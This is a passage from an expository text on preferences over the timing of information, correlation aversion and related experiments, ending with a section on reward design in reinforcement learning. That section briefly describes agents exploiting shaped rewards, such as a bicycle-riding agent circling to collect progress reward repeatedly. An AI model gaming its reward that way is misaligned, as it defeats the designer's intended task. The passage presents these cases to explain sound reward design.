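Dillenberger and Raymond prove that preferences in this framework are recursive exactly when feelings depend on the belief after the news. In G, for example, late news gives the square-root agent a certainty equivalent c of 50 at date 1, and a value of c + √c = 57.07. With early news, c is 100 or 0, so the value is 110 or 0, which averages 55. The agent is therefore recursive and takes plain expectations at date 0, as in Kreps–Porteus preferences. Their result covers only gambles without choices along the way,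 so it doesn't rule out time inconsistency in an agent that can exchange G at the last moment.

In this framework, a dislike of hints can distinguish savouring from a concern with news, whereas a preference for early news is compatible with every model. The square-root agent's anticipation about G averages 7.07 with late news, 6.83 with a 75 per cent hint and 5 with early news. For any agent with a concave h, the hint falls between the other two. When all news counts fully, a loss-averse agent is indifferent between learning everything at date 1 and at date 2, but finds a hint worse than either. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that an agent that cares only about levels of belief can't have these preferences. If it is indifferent between early and late news about every gamble, it is also indifferent to hints.

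### Could any choice refute these models?

Adding states of mind to outcomes seems to make expected utility compatible with any behaviour. In Allais's case, many people change their choice once both options include 66 blank tickets. A defender of expected utility can say that drawing the only losing ticket out of 34 is a bitter disappointment, whereas drawing one of 67 losing tickets is not. The outcomes are then different, so changing the choice doesn't violate the independence axiom. But if a theorist can invent a feeling whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the theory predicts nothing. Caplin seems to have worried about this. In *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), he recalls becoming "obsessed with testability" during his work on psychology and economics.

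The objection succeeds if a theorist can add feelings freely to each outcome, but the models above don't allow that. An agent that feels h(E_1[w_2]) must have the same h for every gamble. If the agent prefers late news to early news about every gamble, h is concave, so the agent must also prefer late news to any early hint, and a preference for the hint would refute the model.

Dillenberger and Raymond show that people's choices could refute even their general framework. If a patient prefers medical test A to test B, the framework implies that he must also prefer a 50 per cent chance of A and otherwise test C to a 50 per cent chance of B and otherwise C, as long as his initial belief about his illness is the same throughout. Many feelings could explain his preference for A, but none that fits the framework would let him reverse it in the mixture. Recursive utility in general does not restrict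 such choices while the initial belief stays fixed.

This test is fairly weak because a patient's choices between medical tests when he is probably ill imply nothing about his choices when he is probably healthy, unless the model restricts how feelings depend on the initial belief. A narrower model makes stronger predictions, but evidence against it rules out less. Dillenberger and Raymond warn that researchers may wrongly conclude that beliefs don't matter when the evidence refutes only a particular formula.

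Choices also can't show when a feeling occurs. The square-root agent's value for G can be written as

E[w_2 + √w_2] + E[√E_1[w_2] − √w_2].

In this form, the agent gets nothing from savouring at date 1 and gets w_2 + √w_2 at date 2, with a correction if the payoff differs from what it expected. Its choices stay the same. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that any preference in their framework can be rewritten so that unchanged beliefs add nothing, and that the three terms are then unique apart from their scale and the zero point of u. An observer can then separate the value of outcomes from the value of information, but only by adopting this convention.

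Physiological evidence can help show when dread occurs. Loewenstein cites an experiment in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a delayed one. Rats waiting for a shock typically have a raised heart rate and blood pressure, which suggests that fear affects them before the shock arrives.

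## What people's choices over gambles show

Four kinds of choice separate most of the models.

- The agent chooses between gamble A, an even chance of (100, 100) or (0, 0), and gamble B, an even chance of (100, 0) or (0, 100).
- The agent chooses whether to learn the result of a gamble early or late, when it can't act on the news.
- At date 0, the agent chooses between a sure payoff at date 1 and a gamble that pays at date 2. At date 1, it can choose again.
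- The agent compares an even chance of 10 or 32 years of life, which averages 21 years, with a sure lifespan.

| What the agent values | A or B | Early or late news | Choosing again | Sure lifespan as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Indifferent | Indifferent | Keeps to its plan | 21 years, or fewer if it discounts |
| Total plus a linear anticipation term | Indifferent | Indifferent | May switch to waiting | More than 21 |
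| Later overall well-being (β below 1) | Indifferent | Indifferent | May switch to the sure payoff | Fewer than 21 |
| Concave function of the total | B | Indifferent | Keeps to its plan | Fewer than 21 |
| Recursive utility with a concave φ | B | Often early | Keeps to its plan | Fewer than 21 |
| Total plus the square root of expected later welfare | Indifferent | Late | May switch to waiting | More than 21 |

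The predictions are about welfare, whereas most experiments pay in money.

### Payments that rise and fall together

In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2018) offered choices like the one between A and B to a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. In one set of choices, the B-type gamble paid 3,850 kroner at one date and 100 at the other, while the A-type gamble paid 3,850 at both dates or 100 at both. The dates were between two weeks and a year apart. The largest prize in any set was 4,500 kroner, then about $900.

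How strongly a person prefers B also depends on how quickly extra money loses value for them and how much they discount. The same people therefore chose between lotteries that paid at once, and between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Andersen and colleagues fitted all three sets of choices together, using a formula equivalent to

V = E[(Σ_t D_t x_t^(1−r))^(1−η)],

where x_t is the payment at date t and D_t is the discount factor. The number r describes how fast money loses value at a single date, and η describes aversion to risk in the whole course. Lotteries that pay at once depend on r and η, choices between dates depend on r and the discount rate, and the A-or-B choices depend on all three. With any one task missing, different combinations of the three numbers would fit equally well.

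The estimate of η was 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40. An additive agent has an η of 0. An agent with an η of 0.32 finds A as good as a sure total of 72 units of welfare, compared with 100 for the additive agent and 50 for the square-root agent.

The effect in money was large. An even chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 at both pays an average total of 3,950. According to the estimates, the average participant would value this gamble the same as a certain total of about 2,430 kroner, split equally between the dates. Setting η to zero and leaving r unchanged raises that amount to about 3,040. Correlation aversion therefore accounts for 612 kroner of the 1,522-kroner risk premium.

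Rohde and Yu (2024), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured the attitude without assuming a formula. They offered 256 students in Rotterdam a gamble that paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates, for instance today and in four weeks. The second payment was the same as the first, the other amount, or independent of the first. For each version, students chose between the gamble and each immediate payment on a list from €1 to €20, and the point where they switched showed how much the gamble was worth to them. The experimenters paid out one decision per student, and average earnings were €18.80.

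On average, students valued opposite payments more than matching ones, by 6 to 8 per cent of the value of the independent version. But Rohde and Yu classified more than a third of the students as neutral towards correlation and between 12 and 17 per cent as liking it. The list's €1 steps may have hidden some weak preferences, because the average effect was only about €1. In an earlier experiment by Ebert and van de Kuilen, participants chose directly between the two kinds of gamble and could not express indifference. They chose the correlation-averse option an average of 1.92 times out of 3, compared with the 1.5 expected from random choices.

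Both studies face the objection that participants can save their payments. If a student puts both payments in the same bank account, matching payments give €10 or €20 in total, and opposite payments always give €15. Anyone who is averse to risk in money prefers the sure €15, even if they would be indifferent between A and B in welfare. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants can't freely move money between dates, which is more plausible for a year than for two weeks.

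In an older experiment, from 1980, Detlof von Winterfeldt offered 18 people gambles over petrol and minced beef instead of money. One choice was between a gamble with an even chance of both goods or neither and a gamble with an even chance of one or the other. According to Andersen and colleagues, all but two people clearly showed the kind of risk aversion that favours the second gamble. Unlike money, these goods can't be paid into a bank account, but the gambles did not involve different dates. The result suggests that a dislike of all-or-nothing gambles is fairly general and can be explained without any concern for the future.

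### A test of expected utility inside the correlation test

The independent version of Rohde and Yu's gamble, C, also tests the broader assumption that people maximise expected utility over courses. C uses two separate coin tosses, so each of the four possible courses has a probability of one quarter. Tossing one coin to choose between A and B, then another to play the chosen gamble, would give the same probabilities. Any agent that maximises expected utility over courses must therefore value C between A and B, whether its utility is additive or a concave function of the total.

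For each pair of dates, only 32 to 42 per cent of students had the same attitude to the step from A to C as to the step from C to B. Across all the dates, Rohde and Yu classified 22 students as finding C better than both A and B, and 26 as finding it worse than both.

Probability weighting can produce such a ranking. Suppose an agent orders courses by their total, from best to worst, and applies a weight to the chance of getting at least a given total. It treats a 25 per cent chance as 0.3, a 50 per cent chance as 0.45 and a 75 per cent chance as 0.55. Its values are then

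- A: 0.45 × 200 = 90
- B: 100, because the total is certain
- C: 0.3 × 200 + (0.55 − 0.3) × 100 = 85.

This agent prefers B to A even though its utility is linear in total welfare. It looks correlation-averse because it gives too little weight to the better outcome of a 50–50 gamble.

Some of the odd rankings may be errors. A student who accidentally gives C a high value will appear to prefer it to both A and B, because both comparisons use that answer. Such errors also create a negative relationship between the two measured attitudes, and Rohde and Yu found one in all three pairs of dates.

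In the Danish data, probability weighting does not explain the preference. When Andersen and colleagues allowed for it, their estimate of η rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Their fitted curve gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of about 0.56, which by itself would favour A. The Danes must therefore be more averse to correlation, on average, than the first estimate implied, because they still chose B as often as they did.

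### Harold Zuercher's bus engines

Studying real decisions made over many years could avoid the artificial stakes of laboratory experiments. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses records that the economist John Rust made famous in 1987. Each month, Zuercher decided whether to replace the engine of each bus in his fleet or keep it and pay maintenance costs that rose with its mileage.

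They fitted a recursive model with one number for risk, α, and another for time, ρ. The model is additive if α equals ρ. They estimated α at 0.10 and ρ at 0.56, which would mean that Zuercher preferred late news. φ is convex in such a model, so he would also prefer A to B, unlike the average Dane.

The evidence is weak. The additive model fits slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.097, so a test at the 5 per cent level would not reject it. The standard error of α is 0.51, larger than the gap between α and ρ. Lu and colleagues also calculate the sure monthly payment that would replace Zuercher's uncertain revenue. It is $120 in one model and $61.60 in the other, but their introduction and results section match these figures to the models in opposite ways. Zuercher was also managing a company's buses, so his decisions may show little about how he valued his own life over time.

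### Who wants to know early?

The experiments on timing don't fit a general preference for early or late news. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* (2020), Nielsen found that the same people could prefer either, depending on how the experimenter presented the prospects. If the result already existed and participants only had to find it out, they preferred to learn it early and would pay for the information. If chance would decide the result later, they preferred to wait and would pay to avoid the information.

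This is a problem for all the models in the table. Participants in both treatments can face the same chances of the same prizes and learn the same things on the same dates. A probability tree doesn't show whether a coin has already been tossed and hidden under a cup or hasn't been tossed yet.

In an experiment from *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024), 125 students at the University of Maryland picked one of three boxes. Either one or two of the boxes contained $10. In two of the problems, all the boxes opened together, at the start or the end of a two-minute wait. In the others, the boxes opened one at a time, a minute apart, and students could see their own box first or last. The table leaves out students who had no strict preference.

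| Boxes with a prize | What students chose between | Share choosing early news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All boxes now or in two minutes | 66% |
| 2 | All boxes now or in two minutes | 65% |
| 1 | Own box first or last | 39% |
| 2 | Own box first or last | 59% |

Opening the other boxes first reveals the result gradually. With one prize, a student's chance of winning starts at a third. It drops to zero if the first box opened contains the prize and otherwise rises to a half. With two prizes, the chance starts at two thirds. It falls to a half if the first box opened contains a prize and otherwise rises to one.

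A recursive agent must make the same choice whether there is one prize or two. If it gets the news gradually instead of opening its own box first, then two times out of three it spends a minute with an even chance of winning, when it would otherwise have known the result. If it dislikes that minute with one prize, it also dislikes it with two. The agent that feels the square root of what it expects must also make the same choice in both cases, because gradual news changes its average feeling during that minute by the same amount. An agent that feels bad news twice as strongly as good news, and counts all news fully, prefers to open its own box first in both cases.

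Gul and colleagues explain the difference by the high and low points of the wait. With one prize, gradual news lets some losers' chance of winning reach a half instead of a third, and it makes nobody's low point worse. With two prizes, it gives some winners a worse low point and nobody a better high point. People who give extra weight to the high points would therefore choose gradual news only when there is one prize.

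However, only 12 per cent of students made the majority choice in all four problems, choosing gradual news with one prize and early news in the other three. Another 19 per cent always chose early news, 11 per cent always chose late news and 16 per cent were always indifferent. The waits were short and the prize was small, although about a third of students would not give up their preferred option for 50 cents.

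### Lottery tickets, shocks and medical tests

Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden, in *Let Me Dream On*, found that a substantial number of participants with real lottery tickets preferred a later drawing, and that the thrill they expected to feel was the main variable explaining this choice. Their feelings while they waited were mostly positive and correlated with what they had predicted. These findings about feelings are better evidence for savouring than the choice alone, because a preference for late news could also come from a convex φ.

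A great majority also preferred one ticket in each of two drawings to two tickets in the same drawing. Savouring may explain this better than a wish to spread risk, because two drawings give a person two occasions to be hopeful. If each drawing has a single prize, correlation aversion would slightly favour holding both tickets in the same drawing, since they can't both win, whereas tickets in separate drawings can.

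The size and kind of payoff also matter. In *Fantasy and Dread* (2017), Ganguly and Tasoff reported that students were more likely to pay to learn a lottery's result early when the prize was larger. In another of their experiments, people who could pay to avoid a herpes test were about three times as likely to avoid the test for the type they feared more. An agent that savours the square root of what it expects would show the opposite pattern with the lottery, because it prefers late news and has more to lose from early news when the prize is larger.

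In a 2016 working paper, *Beliefs and Utility*, Falk and Zimmermann studied people who might receive electric shocks. Most wanted to find out sooner whether they would be shocked, but waiting became more attractive when their surroundings allowed them to avoid thinking about the shocks. Their welfare seems to depend on both how likely a prospect is and how much they think about it.

The strongest field evidence comes from Huntington's disease. A child of an affected parent has about an even chance of inheriting it. A cheap genetic test shows with near certainty whether they have, yet in a 2013 study by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Knowing the result would help them plan for work, retirement and children, so people who avoid the test give up that benefit.

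A simple dislike of early news could explain why they avoid the test. It couldn't explain why, as Oster and her colleagues also found, untested people were too optimistic about their risk and made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it behaved quite differently. Oster and her colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model of chosen optimism. In that model, people can enjoy hopeful beliefs only until a test contradicts them, and holding those beliefs leads them to plan their lives on the wrong assumption. Fear of losing insurance could also deter people from the test, but it would not make them optimistic.

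### The same gamble, valued by its odds

Recursive utility explains attitudes to timing by the curvature of φ. *Temporal Risk Resolution* compares this explanation with one based on probability weighting. In two experiments, people chose between lotteries that paid on the same future date but resolved either now or later. The experiments measured each person's "matching probability". For example, if a person finds a 50 per cent chance that resolves later as good as a 44 per cent chance that resolves now, the matching probability is 44 per cent, and the delay is as bad for that person as lowering the probability by 6 percentage points.

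Probability weighting fitted the data better and predicted choices more accurately. When a lottery resolved later, people were more pessimistic about winning and responded less to changes in the odds. If φ causes the preference for early news, that preference depends on the stakes and on how much welfare the agent has for certain. If the weights cause it, it depends mainly on the odds, so the same person could prefer late news about an unlikely win and early news about a likely one.

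### When the date arrives

To test whether people keep to their plans, an experimenter has to ask the same person about the same gamble on two dates. Asking on a single date about one gamble today and another next year doesn't show whether the person's choices change over time. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, add that both answers must concern the same circumstances. Someone who planned to run but stays home after twisting an ankle is not being inconsistent.

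They also warn that a person's choices can change without their preferences changing. A person may choose kale for tomorrow but ice cream for today because ice cream tempts them only when it is in front of them. In some models of temptation, this person has the same preferences throughout. Most of the evidence on such reversals concerns sure payoffs, so it can't show how people treat a delayed gamble.

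*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein and three colleagues, 2001) describes a small experiment that comes closer. Students could earn a dollar by telling a joke to their class the following week, and they could change their minds when the time came. Six of the nine who had agreed withdrew, and none of the 49 who had refused volunteered.

The sample is tiny, but the direction of the reversals is informative. Caplin and Leahy's anxious agent plans to avoid a risk and then takes it, because the anxious wait is over by then. The students planned to take the risk and then backed out, which suggests that their fear grew as the moment approached. An agent with β below 1 would also back out if the cost came first and the benefit later, but here the embarrassment and the dollar came almost together. Some of the students may have backed out because they couldn't think of a joke.

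Attitudes to risk can change with delay even when people choose only once. In 2011, Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler compared lotteries that resolved and paid at once with lotteries that did both later. People accepted more risk in the delayed lotteries because they weighted probabilities differently, while their valuation of money stayed much the same. *Temporal Risk Resolution* found pessimism instead, but its experiments delayed only the news of the outcome and kept the payment date fixed.

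### Gambles on years of life

Some medical choices are gambles on length of life. In 1978, Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker interviewed 14 patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of surviving five years than radiation did, but it carried a risk of death during the operation. The researchers asked the patients to compare guaranteed periods of survival with gambles between a long period and a short one.

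Most patients were averse to risk and gave great weight to the next few years. Radiation would have been the better choice for many of them, even though fewer patients survived five years with it. A doctor who compared the treatments only by five-year survival would have missed this. The study is small and its interviews used hypothetical gambles, though the patients did face a real choice of treatment.

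Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by health, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Ranking treatments by expected QALYs applies the undiscounted expected total to health. It assumes that patients are risk-neutral about the number of healthy years they get. Most respondents in the 2015 survey of Americans' attitudes to longevity risk were not risk-neutral in this way.

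It is harder to say why. Suppose a patient finds an even chance of living 10 or 32 years as good as living about 19.4 years for certain.

- The patient may maximise the expected square root of total welfare, which gives 19.4 years.
- The patient may discount later years at about 2.7 per cent a year.
- The patient may value every year equally but give the better half of an even gamble a weight of 0.43, which gives 10 + 0.43 × 22 ≈ 19.5 years.

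Weights of this size are realistic. In 2000, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto measured probability weights for gambles on life duration without assuming a formula for the weighting curve. Their participants gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones. If probability weighting is the cause, a health service might still reasonably rank treatments by expected QALYs, because misjudging a 50 per cent chance is no reason to value a later year less.

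### Remembered pain and momentary happiness

When people choose whether to repeat an experience, they rely on what they remember. In the 1993 cold-water experiment, most people chose the longer of two painful trials. In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having kidney stones broken up to rate their pain every minute during the procedure, and later asked them how bad it had been overall.

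The patients' memories of the pain depended on how bad it was at its worst moment and in the last few minutes. Duration hardly mattered, although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes. Suppose a patient has ten minutes of pain at level 7, for a total of 70. Five more minutes at level 3 would raise the total to 85 but lower the average of the worst and final moments from 7 to 5, so the patient would remember the longer procedure as less bad.

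People who want to maximise their total welfare can therefore choose the wrong option. An observer who infers momentary welfare from their choices would conclude that the extra five minutes were pleasant. Gul and colleagues trace their explanation of the box experiment to this line of research, but in that experiment the peaks and troughs are in a wait that has not happened yet.

Robb Rutledge and colleagues measured how happiness moves while people gamble. In a 2014 study, 26 people in a laboratory and more than 18,000 smartphone users chose repeatedly between sure amounts and gambles, and every few rounds they rated how happy they were. A formula of this kind fitted the ratings:

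H_t = k + Σ_{j≤t} γ^(t−j) [a S_j + b EV_j + c (R_j − EV_j)].

S_j is the sure amount if the person chose it in round j. If they chose the gamble, EV_j is its expected value and R_j is its result. The difference R_j − EV_j is the prediction error. The number γ is below 1, so the effect of each round soon fades.

Both b and c were positive, and c was larger. A good prospect raises happiness by itself, which supports including anticipation in felt welfare. But for a given result, a higher expectation lowers happiness afterwards, because the last two terms sum to c R_j − (c − b) EV_j. If b is 0.5 and c is 1, winning 100 in gamble G adds 75 and winning nothing subtracts 25. The average is 25, which is b times the expected value, because prediction errors average zero when expectations are correct.

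These ratings reflect responses to both prospects and news, so neither a pure savouring model nor a pure news model would fit them. They don't show that people want to maximise this kind of happiness. The rounds also lasted seconds and had small stakes, which is very different from waiting a decade to learn whether one has a disease.

### Separating the explanations

A person who prefers early news may have a practical use for it that an observer can't see. Ergin and Sarver show in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* that people with a broad class of timing preferences choose exactly as if they could take an unobserved action between the early news and the late news. For example, someone who maximises the expected total would pay to see G's coin early if they could privately exchange G for a sure 40. An observer who didn't know about the exchange would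 think they were paying for useless information.

It is also hard to tell curvature from anticipation using choices about one gamble. A person who values G at 45 may dislike risk in welfare, may expect to be anxious for one date, or may give an even chance a weight of 0.45. Varying the wait helps to separate these explanations. If the anxious person from Caplin and Leahy's model has to wait two dates instead of one, the value they place on G falls to 40. An agent that maximises a concave function of total welfare still values G at 45, as does one with fixed probability weights. Recursive utility is harder to rule out, because other good and bad things happen to people while they wait, and these can make the timing of news matter to a recursive agent too.

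To separate curvature from probability weighting, an experimenter can keep the probabilities the same and change only the amounts. In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a "trade-off" method that does this. Suppose a person finds an even chance of 24 or 2 years as good as an even chance of 20 or 5 years. If π is the weight on the better result and u is the utility of years, then

π[u(24) − u(20)] = (1 − π)[u(5) − u(2)].

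Next, the experimenter finds the x that makes an even chance of x or 2 years as good as an even chance of 24 or 5. The right-hand side is the same as before, so u(x) − u(24) must equal u(24) − u(20), whatever π is. If x is 28, utility rises in a straight line over this range. If x is 30, each extra year adds less utility than the one before.

The method can't show why a later year adds less, because a person who discounts and a person with a concave function of total welfare could both answer 30. Repeating the questions at a different quality of life would help distinguish them, since the answers would change for an agent with an exponential φ but not for a discounter. Riskless choices between having good years early and having them late would provide another check.

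Tests of correlation aversion should use payoffs that people have to experience on the day, such as meals or unpleasant tasks, so that they can't save a payoff from one date for the other. Comparing A, B and C also tests expected utility, and asking about C more than once would show how much of the disagreement is due to error. Ratings of hope and fear during the wait can add information that choices don't provide. In the lottery-ticket experiment, such ratings linked choosing a later drawing to a thrill that people predicted beforehand and then largely felt.

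## Reward, expected value and gambles in artificial agents

An observer has to infer a person's values from their choices, whereas engineers specify the quantity that an artificial agent is trained to maximise. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, that quantity is usually the expected discounted sum of rewards.

### Reward sums and value functions

A reinforcement learner acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and standard training looks for the policy with the highest

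E[Σ_t β^t r_t],

the familiar discounted total with reward r_t in place of welfare. Computer scientists usually write the discount factor as γ.

Many training methods also estimate a value function, v(s), which is the expected discounted sum of later rewards from state s under the agent's policy. The best action is the one with the highest r + β E[v(s′)], where s′ is the next state. The value function is only a forecast of rewards. If the outcomes of gamble G are rewards of 100 or 0 and there is no discounting, the state before the coin lands has a value of 50, but the agent never receives that 50 on top of the 100 or 0.

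Learners estimate values because there are usually too many states to calculate every value exactly. In an example from Sargent and Stachurski, a shop that stocks up to ten copies of each of 100 books has 11^100 possible inventories. A learner typically starts with a rough estimate and corrects it after each step by moving v(s) towards r + βv(s′). The gap is a prediction error, like the one that shifted people's happiness in Rutledge's gambling study, but the learner uses it only to correct its estimate.

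Reward need not be welfare either. A chess program may receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but this doesn't imply that winning is good for the program. The trained system may not even pursue reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue aims that its reinforcement learning did not encourage.

### Paying an agent for its prospects

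Suppose a designer wants the agent to seek promising positions, and at each step gives it a bonus of 0.2 times the reward it can still expect. This bonus is the linear anticipation term again, so the agent prefers G to a sure 55 at date 1, by 70 to 66, whereas under the original reward it would prefer the 55.

The extra reward can also stop the agent from finishing its task. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 100 at any step, and the designer's estimate of its remaining reward stays at 100 until it does. Without discounting or a deadline, the agent receives 20 for each step it waits, so it never collects the 100.

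In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward for progress again and again.

The designer can avoid this by rewarding changes in the agent's prospects instead of their level. Each state s has a fixed number P(s), called its potential, which is 0 at the end of the task. Without discounting, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is P(s′) − P(s). Suppose the potential is 8 in the starting state, 11 when the agent holds the sure 55 and 10 when it holds G.

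| | Sure 55 | G |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward on choosing | 11 − 8 = 3 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Extra reward while waiting | – | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Extra reward at the end | 0 − 11 = −11 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Total extra reward | −8 | −8 |
| Expected total reward | 47 | 42 |

The intermediate potentials cancel, just as good and bad news cancel for an agent that counts them equally. Only −P(start) remains, so the sure 55 still leads by 5. A bicycle rider rewarded this way would lose on one side of the loop what it gained on the other.

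Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result for Markov decision processes. With discounting, the extra reward has to be

βP(s′) − P(s).

Subject to the conditions below, adding it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potentials are. If the task ends, the potential must be 0, or at least the same, at every ending. Otherwise the agent could gain by steering towards an ending with a high potential. If the task never ends, it is enough that β is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds.

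If the designer discounts future rewards but omits the factor β in front of P(s′), so that the agent receives P(s′) − P(s), each later state s the agent passes through adds (1 − β)P(s) to the total, discounted at the previous step's rate. With β = 0.9, the agent receives a tenth of the potential for every step it spends in a promising state, so the total again includes a forward-looking term.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

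Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows what the potentials do during learning. A learner that receives the extra reward makes the same updates as one that receives only the original reward but starts with the potentials as its first estimates of value. For the first learner, the prediction error is

[r + βP(s′) − P(s)] + βv(s′) − v(s).

For the second, whose estimates are v + P, it is

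r + β[v(s′) + P(s′)] − [v(s) + P(s)],

which is the same number. The potentials therefore act as an initial forecast. A good one can speed up learning, but it adds nothing to what the agent values.

### Which preferences reduce to a sum of rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that maximising an expected sum of rewards can express everything we mean by a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the hypothesis excludes goals that an agent can't compare, or can't measure on a single scale. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out exactly which preferences the hypothesis fits.

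We can start from an agent's preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, each history has a utility, and we can call the change in utility at each step a reward. For an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total welfare, the first 100 units of welfare would give a reward of 10 and the next 100 a reward of about 4.1.

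However, that reward depends on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning normally uses a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". In the simplest case, without discounting, the axiom requires that an agent facing an even chance of two histories doesn't care which of them has an extra step added at the beginning.

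Suppose the extra step gives welfare of 100, and each of the two histories is a single date, one with welfare of 100 and the other with 0. Adding the step to the good history gives an even chance of (100, 100) or 0. Adding it to the bad history gives an even chance of 100 or (100, 0), so the total is 100 either way. A correlation-averse agent prefers the second gamble, so it violates this form of the axiom.

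The general form lets the discount factor vary with the step. The utility of a step followed by a history h is then

u(step, h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h),

where γ(step) lies between 0 and 1. The square-root agent still fails. For a step worth 100, followed by a total of x, it would need √(100 + x) = 10 + γ√x. If x is 100, γ has to be 0.41, but if x is 300, it has to be 0.58.

An agent with the exponential utility 1 − e^(−kx) passes, although it too is correlation-averse, because

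1 − e^(−k(w+x)) = (1 − e^(−kw)) + e^(−kw) × (1 − e^(−kx)).

With k = 0.02, a date with welfare 100 has a reward of 0.86 and a discount factor of 0.14, while a date with welfare 0 has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. The gamble between (100, 100) and (0, 0) is worth 0.49, and the gamble between (100, 0) and (0, 100) 0.86. An engineer could therefore train a correlation-averse agent on a Markov reward by discounting the future more heavily after good steps, but that reward would not equal the agent's welfare.

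Some simple tasks cannot be expressed this way. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward captures certain combinations of task and environment. Bowling and colleagues discuss one such task, in which an agent should take different actions in two states. If each action earns a fixed reward in each state, the two acceptable policies together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The argument resembles the two-date proof of Broome's theorem, because in both, additivity prevents the value of one part from depending on another.

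Extra memory often solves the problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses an action that gives 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus a multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first result guarantees a total of 1, which scores higher if the multiple exceeds 2. The agent can choose the opposite only if its state records the first result, just as the square-root agent needs to record its running total.

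An agent that cares about the timing of news violates a different axiom, independence over whole histories. Histories include observations, so seeing G's coin at date 1 and seeing it at date 2 produce different histories. The recursive square-root agent doesn't care when it makes an observation whose result it already knows, so it values each early history the same as the matching late one. Independence then requires it to value an even chance of the early histories the same as an even chance of the late ones. But it values 21 followed by G at 60.7 with early news and at 46 with late news.

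Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses objects that look more suitable for such an agent. His "prospects" combine a starting state with a policy, so all the uncertainty is still unresolved, and he compares them to Kreps and Porteus's temporal lotteries. To the expected-utility axioms he adds three more:

- Parts of a policy that the agent will never carry out don't matter.
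- The agent ranks later plans in the same way before and after its present action.
- Changes to the policy in the far future eventually make almost no difference.

Pitis derives

U(s, a) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′)],

where the discount factor Γ can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

A recursive agent keeps to its plans, so it satisfies the consistency axiom. But its value today is a nonlinear function of E[U(s′)], such as √(21 + e²) in the earlier example, while Pitis's formula is linear. His proof gets linearity by treating a policy that tosses a coin at the next date as equivalent to a coin toss now. An agent that cares about when the coin is tossed would reject that step.

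Pitis's axioms don't imply a constant discount factor. In his main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths at different heights, and can jump to a lower path but not climb to a higher one. He assigns utilities to seven possible walks that satisfy all the axioms, but no reward with a constant discount factor can reproduce those utilities. He also proves that if an optimal policy exists, some reward with a constant discount factor makes it optimal and gives it the right value. That reward may still reverse the ranking of worse policies, which matters if the agent never finds the best one.

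### Discounting without changes of plan

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *Time Consistent Discounting* which discount weights let an artificial agent keep to its plans. The weights can change with the agent's age, so at step k it maximises the expected value of Σ_t d(k, t) r_t, where d(k, t) is the weight it gives at step k to the reward r_t at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, at every step, its weights on current and future rewards are proportional to its initial weights on those rewards. For example, if reward at step 10 initially counts twice as much as reward at step 11, it must still count twice as much when step 10 arrives.

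If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting meets the condition, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955. The hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + κn), where n is the delay and κ is a positive number, does not meet it. With κ = 0.2 a day, an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later it prefers $100 at once to $110 the next day. An agent that counts all reward before a fixed date equally, and nothing after it, is consistent.

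An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can do very badly. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can stop once, for a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it counts only the present step and the next one, it always plans to stop at the next step for a slightly larger reward, so it never stops and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with β = 0.9 values stopping at the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it plans to stop at the third step and keeps to that plan.

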